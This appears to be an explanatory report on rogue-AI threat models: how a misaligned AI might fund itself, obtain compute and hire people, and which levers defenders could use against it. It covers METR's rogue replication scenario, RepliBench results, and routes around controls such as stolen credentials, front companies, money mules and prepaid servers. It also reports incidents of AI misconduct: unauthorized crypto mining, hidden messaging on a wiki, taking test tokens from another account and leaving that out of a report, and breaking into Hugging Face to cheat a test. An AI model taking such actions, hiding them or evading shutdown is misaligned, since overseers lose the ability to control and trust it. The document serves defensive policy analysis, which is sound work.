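An AI needs money mainly to buy the other things on the list. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out when an AI could support itself:

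**expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts**

Their examples suggest that this is possible, but with only a small profit. One developer reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. A cheap recent model reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. If the blogging agent's costs were that low, it made a profit of about $32. A 20% rise in costs would have eliminated that profit, much as a small rise in sending costs would have done for a spammer who rented a botnet.

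Qu and colleagues point out that shutting down the only machine an AI runs on stops it, however much money it has. To survive this, the AI would have to start new copies faster than defenders closed the old ones. If defenders close each copy after 30 days on average, each copy has to start more than one successor in that time. A copy that earns $32 a week after expenses would have about $137 to spend on this, and if setting up a new copy costs more than that, the population shrinks. Closing copies after 15 days would halve the budget to about $69. But an AI that steals its compute pays little or nothing for a new copy, so reducing its income would not slow it down in this way.

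An AI might also need people to install hardware, pass an identity check or turn stolen money into something it can spend. People will do much of this work for pay. Small online tasks need little or no human help, but building a private data center would take a lot, from finding a site to maintaining the equipment. Each person involved might steal the equipment or go to the police.

### METR's scenario and the argument over compute

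METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) describes a scenario in which AI agents that no one controls make money, use it to obtain compute, and run more copies of themselves.

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and persuades a company to send a payment to the wrong account. METR estimated that if AI agents captured 5% of this market, they would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At a dollar an hour per agent, $100 million would pay for about 11,000 agents running around the clock for a year.

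That is a generous estimate. The 5% is an assumption, the most capable models cost more to run, and the agents would face the same problem as human fraudsters getting the money out of the banking system. They would also have to compete with human fraudsters and other AI agents.

METR thought that agents with money could obtain chips and spread them across enough locations to make a complete shutdown difficult. It found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue agents. This is weaker than predicting that one will appear, because several obstacles can together stop most attempts even if each can be overcome.

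METR did not make this scenario a priority, though it considered some of the abilities involved worth testing because they matter for other threats. There is a good case for ranking it lower because rogue agents would probably have far fewer chips than the leading AI companies, which could use their own AI systems for defense. An AI inside one of those companies would also start much closer to a large supply of compute.

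In an online forum, researchers argued about whether defenders could keep rogue agents from getting compute. One accepted that the agents' crimes would be hard to stop but thought it would be relatively easy to stop the agents from paying for compute. Large operations would also be easier to detect.

Others replied that an enormous number of chips were already in circulation and that some companies rented them out while asking customers few questions. One participant had rented three eight-chip servers the week before without an identity check. Controls in the United States and allied countries would not be enough if other countries had laxer rules. The agents might also steal compute, and no one was sure whether buying or stealing it would work better.

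The main defender of this view claimed only that roughly human-level rogue agents might be hard to eliminate completely. He thought the world could keep them away from most chips, and that their position would get worse as companies handled newer chips with more care. He also did not think the ability to survive was enough to make them a serious danger.

The two sides were therefore partly arguing about different goals. Restricting compute sales could keep the number of rogue copies small, even if some survived. That would be valuable against an AI whose plan needed thousands of copies, but much less so against one that needed a few servers for a week.

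### What AI systems have managed to obtain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench to test for the abilities an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. Its tasks include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the checks that financial companies make on new customers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

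The models did best at obtaining money and compute. They were weaker at the later stages, installing a copy on new machines and keeping access to them. To replicate in the real world, an AI would have to get through all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had one attempt and an independent 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI also cautions that the tasks are simplified, so a high score does not mean a model could do the same things outside the test.

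These results are already old. In a more direct test of earning money, part of METR's 2026 project, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much as it could. 80,000 Hours reports that it made nothing in any of its four runs. Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

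Freelance work is another possible source of income. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete whole freelance projects. Qu and colleagues cited a 2025 success rate of 2.5% as evidence that agents were not yet ready to support themselves. They expected more kinds of work to become profitable as models grew more efficient and computing got cheaper. They also noted that no comprehensive test measured both what an agent earned and what it cost to run, so even a high success rate would not show that an agent could live on its income.

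In real incidents, AI systems have mostly taken what they needed without paying for it:

- **Compute.** An experimental agent called ROME used chips that its developers had set aside for its training to mine cryptocurrency, without anyone telling it to, as Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes.
- **Communication.** OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as their own message board for about two months, Fortune (2026) reported in September.
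- **Money.** In June 2026 an OpenAI research model needed to pay fees on a test version of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. It had no permission to spend any tokens, but it spent some from another account. It left this out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it only three months later, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*.

The amounts were small, and the test tokens had little value outside the network. But closing merchant accounts or freezing bank transfers would not have prevented any of these incidents, because no one was selling anything and no money passed through a bank.

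They are weaker evidence about an AI that has left its developer. As far as the reports show, these systems ran on compute that someone else paid for, so they had little reason to earn a steady income. A copy running outside the developer might also begin by stealing access, but it can lose that access as soon as the owner notices, so it would have to keep finding more or start paying.

### An attacker that does not need a profit

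Most successes against spam and fraud depended on the profit motive. Banks and payment processors stopped serving counterfeit software sellers because the fees no longer covered the fines. Some booters closed after PayPal froze their accounts. Their owners could have kept operating at a loss, but they had no reason to.

An AI with another goal might have no such reason to stop. If it is trying to stay in operation, damage a rival system or finish a task that someone gave it, it needs enough resources to do that, but the resources do not have to bring in more than they cost.

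Some of this is true of people as well. The owners of the bulletproof host MaxiDed had reason to run it at a loss for the sake of their file-sharing service. State-backed hackers and political activists don't expect each attack to pay for itself either. So the relevant difference is between attackers who want a profit and those who want something else, and AI systems could belong to either group. Someone who sets up an AI to make money and keeps control of it may quit when the money runs out, as a spammer would.

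An AI that runs at a loss can last until its savings are gone:

**days remaining = savings ÷ (daily costs − daily income)**

As a made-up example, take an AI that has saved $100,000, spends $500 a day and earns $300:

| Change | Days remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| Compute and other costs rise by half | 222 |
| Defenders cut off all its income | 200 |
| Defenders freeze half its savings | 250 |

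A pharmacy program that lost all its income would be in trouble at once, but this AI would have more than six months to find another source, which might be long enough to finish what it was doing. Qu and colleagues similarly note that an agent does not need a steady income, since it can earn money in some periods and live on it in others. The AI could also cut its costs by running fewer copies.

An AI that acts only once is even harder to stop through its finances. If it has already paid for a month of compute and needs two weeks, closing its payment account on the first day won't interrupt its work. Repeated interventions worked against the software sellers because the sellers continued to need the banks. Defenders have to act before an AI gets a resource it needs only once.

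The Hugging Face incident shows that an AI can pursue something other than money without grand ambitions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were trying to get a high score on a test of their hacking ability and broke in to cheat. OpenAI had chosen the goal and deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Higher costs would not have discouraged the models unless they had used up a budget or counted against the score.

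Profit becomes important again if the AI needs to grow. To buy more compute each month, it has to bring in more than it spends, whatever it plans to do with the compute. Financial pressure could then limit the AI's size even if it did not make the AI give up. It would have little effect on an AI that did not need to grow, or one that could steal compute as fast as it lost it.

The methods used against spammers and fraudsters would therefore carry over unevenly:

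| Pressure | Effect on a criminal business | Effect on an AI with another goal |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fees and fines | May remove the profit, so the owners quit | Uses up its savings faster and slows its growth |
| Lost customers | Takes away the reason for being in business | Matters only if the AI lives on what it sells |
| Frozen funds | Takes past earnings and makes it harder to continue | Prevents purchases, but not theft or the use of what it has already paid for |
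| Fear of arrest | Drives some operators out | May drive away human helpers |
| Loss of servers | Interrupts sales until the owners find new ones | Stops the copies on those servers |

The first two depend mostly on the profit motive. Freezing funds also works against an AI that does not want a profit, if it has to buy things. Loss of servers would affect any AI, even one that was rich, patient or indifferent to cost, because an AI needs hardware to run on.

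Even then, the effect differs from that of a botnet takedown. Srizbi's infected computers stopped sending spam when they lost their control servers, but a copy of an AI that has its own weights can decide what to do next without a central server. Defenders would have to cut off each copy's compute, and a stored copy of the weights could run again if a person or another AI found a machine for it.

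Human helpers are the exception to most of this, because someone who moves money or installs chips for an AI probably does it for the pay and can go to prison for it. An AI that needs many such people would depend on the profit motive, since they could quit when the pay stopped or the risk became too great.

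## Which suppliers defenders could cut off from a misaligned AI

An AI running outside its developer's data center would need compute constantly, and money whenever it could not steal what it needed. Cloud companies and chip makers supply compute, payment companies move money, and each can refuse a customer. Whether a refusal would hurt an AI depends on the same things as it did for spammers: how few suppliers there are, how quickly the AI could find another, who can act and how fast, and how many other customers would suffer.

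### Payments

The fullest argument for using payments is Denton's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, which gives its authors' views and not the bank's. Regulators had mostly looked at the chips that companies use to train AI models. Denton pointed out that giving a trained model tools can make it much more capable, and that money is an especially useful tool because an AI can use it to hire people or buy compute.

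Payments are also easy to measure, and most pass through a small number of banks and card networks that can see and block them. These companies already do so to enforce sanctions and money laundering laws. Denton suggested five controls on AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision):

- registration of every wallet an agent controls
- tighter management of the software connections that agents use to reach payment services
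- limits on how much an agent can spend, and on what
- alerts when an agent makes unusual payments
- powers, prepared in advance, to block agents in an emergency

A government could relax these rules later if the danger turned out to be small.

Payment companies have begun to build systems that could support such controls. In the schemes that Visa and Mastercard announced in 2025, an agent gets a token, which is a substitute for the customer's card number tied to that agent and to limits the customer has set. The card's issuer can cancel the token without cancelling the card. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google and a group of payment companies introduced the same year, adds a signed record of what the customer authorized. Another standard, x402, lets websites charge agents in stablecoins for each request.

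These systems work well for an agent whose owner wants it to be recognized. Denton mentions a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking first. A $20 limit on its token would have stopped the purchase. But canceling tokens would not stop an AI that pays with a stolen card or persuades someone to open an account for it.

Denton wanted stricter rules for agents than for people, which would give an agent a good reason to pass as a person. When Visa labeled pharmacies high-risk, they similarly disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. Spending limits could also be evaded. If a regulator limited each agent to $500 a day, an AI would need 200 accounts to buy $100,000 of compute in one day. Getting them would be difficult if each account required a different, properly identified person, but much less so if the AI could recruit money mules as easily as scammers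 do.

Denton thought imperfect enforcement was enough if it made misbehavior difficult. That standard is reasonable against an AI that needs to make many large payments, but too low against one that needs only a single payment to go through.

### Cryptocurrency and smart contracts

An AI could use cryptocurrency to keep its money out of banks' reach. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that such access creates dangers that ordinary money does not. No company can freeze or reverse a bitcoin payment, whether it is a ransom or an AI's purchase. Anyone with the private key, a secret number, can spend the coins, and the public record does not show whether an address belongs to a person or an AI.

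A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out automatically when certain conditions are met. In most cases, not even its creator can change or delete it. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that is told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings and does so by setting up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Even if the developer found the agent and shut it down, the contract could keep taking money from new victims.

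Smart contracts might also make it easier for an AI to hire people. Someone who would not trust an anonymous employer to pay might accept a job if a contract already held the fee and would release it on completion. The payment could arrive even after defenders had shut the AI down. However, the contract has to check that the work is done, which would be fairly easy for a piece of data but difficult for a job like installing servers in a warehouse.

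Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, as Tether did with Xinbi's, but nobody can freeze bitcoin held under the owner's own key. Marino and Juels state flatly that blockchain accounts can never be frozen, which is too broad, and they acknowledge the stablecoin exception elsewhere. They also acknowledge that Ethereum's users have rolled back its transaction record at least once, but defenders could not rely on this as a routine response because it requires wide agreement across the network.

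Other cryptocurrencies are still easiest to stop at the exchange where their owner cashes out. An AI could look for an exchange with lax checks, as ransomware gangs do, or try to avoid exchanges by spending its cryptocurrency directly.

The argument therefore depends on what an AI could buy with cryptocurrency. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an essay by soniafpearson, is about agents that no one can trace to a legally responsible person or company. It argues that these agents need compute, hardware and energy, which people sell for ordinary money through channels the law can reach. An agent with a fortune in cryptocurrency might still have trouble spending it. Marino and Juels expect that some suppliers would sell compute through smart contracts without knowing who was buying. Both could be right at different scales, since a few servers are much easier to buy anonymously than tens of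 thousands of chips.

### Cloud compute

A cloud company can turn off a rented server within minutes, which stops any copy of an AI running on it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have well over half of the cloud market. But many smaller companies rent out AI chips, and an AI that already has an account with one of them could move there quickly. If the AI took an hour to set up each new server and the provider took a day to notice it, the AI would be down only 4% of the time.

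Customer identity checks would make new accounts slower to open. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and report when customers used their services to train large AI models. The rule would also have let the department restrict customers from particular countries. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) summarizes the proposal.

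The proposal came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export control agency. It was part of an effort to detect foreign cyberattacks and stop foreigners from using American services against the United States, according to BIS's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposal drew on a 2021 executive order about cyberattacks and parts of the Biden administration's order on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule.

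The rule would have had large gaps even if it had taken effect. An AI using an American's stolen account would look like a domestic customer. The reports on training would not cover an AI that only ran copies of a finished model.

Another US rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting around export controls by using restricted chips remotely in another country. Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

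This rule probably wouldn't find a misaligned AI, which it was not designed to do. It depends on where a customer is headquartered, so an AI could use a front company somewhere else. The threshold for "significant" compute is also high, at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers. The 10-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would fit on eight such servers.

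A general identity check would cover far more customers, but soniafpearson lists several ways around it: providers that ignore the rules, privately owned hardware, stolen credentials, and people who rent servers on an agent's behalf. The essay borrows a possible response from maritime law, which is to treat an unregistered agent as suspect, like a ship without a nationality. Every law-abiding cloud company could refuse to serve such an agent, and governments could make people liable for doing business with one.

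According to the essay, this would mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. Still, each time another provider joined, an unregistered agent would have fewer providers to turn to, much as the counterfeit software sellers ran out of banks willing to serve them.

#### Knowing which customer to cut off

A cloud company also has to work out which customer is the AI. Even AI developers, who can read their own models' work, have trouble detecting the models' misbehavior. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The system caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time.

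OpenAI changed its procedures after its models broke into Hugging Face. When its monitoring system raises an alarm, staff must now pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Businesses that use agents can buy similar controls. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs, for a single request or for the company's whole account.

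These tools are for companies watching agents they run themselves. A cloud company normally knows much less about what its customers do. It can see their payments, how heavily they use its chips, and how much data they send, and it receives complaints from people they attack. An AI that paid its bills and attacked no one could look like any other business. Closer monitoring might reveal it, but would also expose the private work of honest customers.

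### Chips and data centers

There are many cloud companies, but nearly all depend on the same few chip makers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the advanced ones. TSMC uses machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, can make. A competitor would need years to build an equivalent factory, even with plenty of money, so these companies are harder to replace than any supplier to the spam trade was.

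*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, whose scarcity helped governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It recommends that governments keep track of the most powerful chips and keep them away from terrorists and small hostile states by monitoring shipments, maintaining inventories and building location tracking into the chips.

One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond:

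**greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2**

If a chip's reply reaches a server within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area further. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because network traffic can also cause delays.

Location tracking could reveal that a chip sold to a company in Singapore had ended up somewhere else, but not who was using a chip that had stayed in its registered data center. It therefore would not detect an AI that rented compute from a legitimate company.

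Requiring an "operating license" for AI chips would give defenders more control. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that the chips should stop working without valid authorization, Axios reports. If each license lasted 30 days, for example, and the authorities found out which chips an AI was using and refused to renew their licenses, those chips would stop working within 30 days, or after 15 days on average. Daily licenses would cut the AI off within a day, but a fault in the licensing system could shut down hospitals and businesses just as quickly. Whoever controlled the system would also have enormous power, and a capable AI would have a strong reason to break into it.

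The think tank said that versions of this technology already existed but needed better protection against tampering. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to use it, which could be difficult, since even the United States has struggled to settle on worldwide export rules. The Biden administration issued a global licensing system in January 2025, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the system. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department withdrew a separate draft rule for worldwide permits in March 2026. The November rule formally removed most of the Biden system, including its export category for model weights. It also added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand over concerns about diversion.

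#### Chips already in use

Controls on new chips would take years to cover most of the world's compute. Suppose 10 million AI chips are in use, and manufacturers sell 5 million a year that need a license to operate. If no one retires the old chips, half of all chips will still run without a license after two years, and a third after four.

Those controls would gradually limit how large an AI could grow. But the AI in the earlier example needs only 64 chips to run one copy of a large model, a negligible fraction of 10 million. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding location tracking through a firmware update, which could reach some chips already installed. But the chips' owners would have to cooperate, and an owner who was hiding chips would have no reason to install the update.

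Smaller models may not need specialized chips. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Controlling every computer that could run it would require controlling personal computers in general. Such a model could still run simple scams or watch for a chance to start a larger copy.

#### Cutting the power

A large data center is hard to hide or move, and it needs a lot of electricity. If defenders know that a misaligned AI is running in one, the operator can turn off the machines or cut the power to the building. Other customers lose service too, but the damage is limited to one site. This works only if the AI has no copy elsewhere and the people in charge are willing to do it.

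If they refuse, another country might intervene. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments could sabotage a rival's dangerous AI project, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centers. They hope the threat alone would deter such projects. Carrying it out could start a war, so it is much more dangerous than asking an operator to turn off the power.

### Emergency measures

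Defenders who did not know where an AI was running would have much worse options. Vermeer (2025) examined three of them for RAND, a research organization, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. The analysis assumes that an AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and poses an immediate, catastrophic threat. It covers only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might be able to carry out quickly by itself. It leaves out cutting the power to particular data centers, though Vermeer thought such local measures would probably be better if defenders knew where the AI was running.

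#### Electromagnetic pulses

A nuclear weapon exploding high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. At its strongest, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a wire one centimeter long. A windowless building with metal walls would reduce this to about 50 volts, and many devices have some protection of their own. Without setting off a real weapon, no one can be sure how much equipment would fail.

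Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. They would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack and retaliate. The pulses could also destroy power grids that people would need to survive and to fight the AI. Vermeer concluded that this approach might not be viable.

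#### Shutting down the internet

Two upstream providers were able to cut off McColo by themselves. Shutting down the whole internet the same way would require nearly all the largest networks to withdraw their routes at about the same time. Most of these networks are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes through smaller networks.

The domain name system looks more concentrated. Twelve organizations, nine of them based in the United States, run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. But other servers keep copies of the root servers' data, so most lookups would still work for about a day if the root servers went offline. An AI could also save the numerical addresses it needed and avoid domain names, as Rustock did.

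Defenders could instead disconnect the internet's physical links. There are more than 1,000 internet exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimated that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt a large majority of traffic. Satellites and private cables would still carry some traffic.

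All these methods would harm hospitals, banks, emergency services and anyone else who relies on the internet. They would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread or coordinate, but copies already running could continue. People would then have to find and remove those copies without using the internet to organize the work.

#### Using other AI systems

The third option is to release software against the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the AI needed. "Hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunter/killer AI could run on whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have only the computing power it could steal.

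Vermeer thought such tools were more likely to work than the other two options, but they remain speculative. A hunter AI that followed strict limits might lose to a rogue AI that had none, and removing those limits could turn the hunter into a second rogue AI.

Vermeer concluded that existing tools might not stop an AI that had already spread worldwide, and recommended prevention and agreements between governments before a crisis. Such agreements would allow many local shutdowns instead of one destructive global measure. RAND has also begun to test how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

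### How dependent a capable AI would be

One argument for cutting off an AI's suppliers is that large-scale AI depends on fewer companies than spam did. Pharmacies that lost their banks found others abroad, but an AI trying to get 100,000 of the newest chips would not have comparable alternatives. Almost all such chips come from the same factories, and only large companies and governments can house and power so many in one place. Defenders could limit the AI's growth by watching the largest buyers and data centers, without finding every copy of it. They could also use their own much larger supply of compute to look for the remaining copies.

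Cutting off compute would also work against an AI that did not care about profit. Even a partial cutoff could prevent the plans that need the most chips.

The opposing argument is that a capable AI would expect to be cut off and prepare for it. Huione bought a stake in a rival marketplace five months before Telegram banned its channels, and some pill sellers kept spare bank accounts. An AI could rent servers in several countries, pay in advance and store copies of its weights before it did anything suspicious. It could also hide among legitimate customers, as MaxiDed's customers did at hundreds of ordinary hosting companies. It might already have what it needed by the time defenders agreed that it was dangerous.

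A misaligned AI might also find protectors. A company could be reluctant to shut down a system that brought in much of its revenue, and employees or users might believe the AI's account of events. A government that relied on an AI for its economy or army could treat a foreign demand to turn it off as an attack. The law could conceivably offer some protection too. soniafpearson notes that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed in 2026 that AI agents should be able to own and manage their own corporations, although several US states have considered laws against legal personhood for AI.

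Concentration could even help an AI that was already inside one of the main suppliers. A rogue AI at a leading developer or cloud company would be close to a large share of the world's compute, and it might have deceived the people able to cut it off. This seriously weakens the argument that concentrated suppliers make AI easy to control. The argument is much stronger for an AI that has left its developer, has no powerful protector, and needs to grow.

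Both sides have reason to want suppliers to act early, before an AI has spread or made itself valuable to someone powerful. No one has tried most of these measures against an AI that was resisting, so the times in this table are rough estimates based on how the suppliers work.

| Lever | Concentration | Time for the AI to replace it | Who can act, and how fast | Who else is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
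| Cards and bank accounts | A few card networks, many banks | Days or weeks, or minutes with a stolen card | Banks and networks, within minutes of identifying the account | Customers they wrongly suspect |
| Stablecoins | A few large issuers | Hours, if sellers accept another token | The issuer, within hours | Owners of tokens frozen by mistake |
| Bitcoin and similar currencies | No issuer, many exchanges | Hours or days to find another exchange | Exchanges, when the AI cashes out | Honest customers of a blocked exchange |
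| Cloud compute | A few giants, many small companies | Minutes or hours | The provider, within minutes of identifying the customer | Customers who lose privacy or service |
| New AI chips | Very high | Years | Governments and chip makers, over months or years | Lawful buyers in restricted countries |
| Power to a data center | One operator per site | Minutes if a copy is ready elsewhere, otherwise much longer | The operator, within minutes | Everyone else using the site |
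| Worldwide internet shutdown | Low, with many spare routes | Unknown, but the AI might find other routes | Many companies and governments, with long preparation | Nearly everyone |
| Electromagnetic pulses | Does not apply | Unknown, since shielded machines may survive | Nuclear-armed governments, quickly | Whole countries, with a risk of nuclear war |
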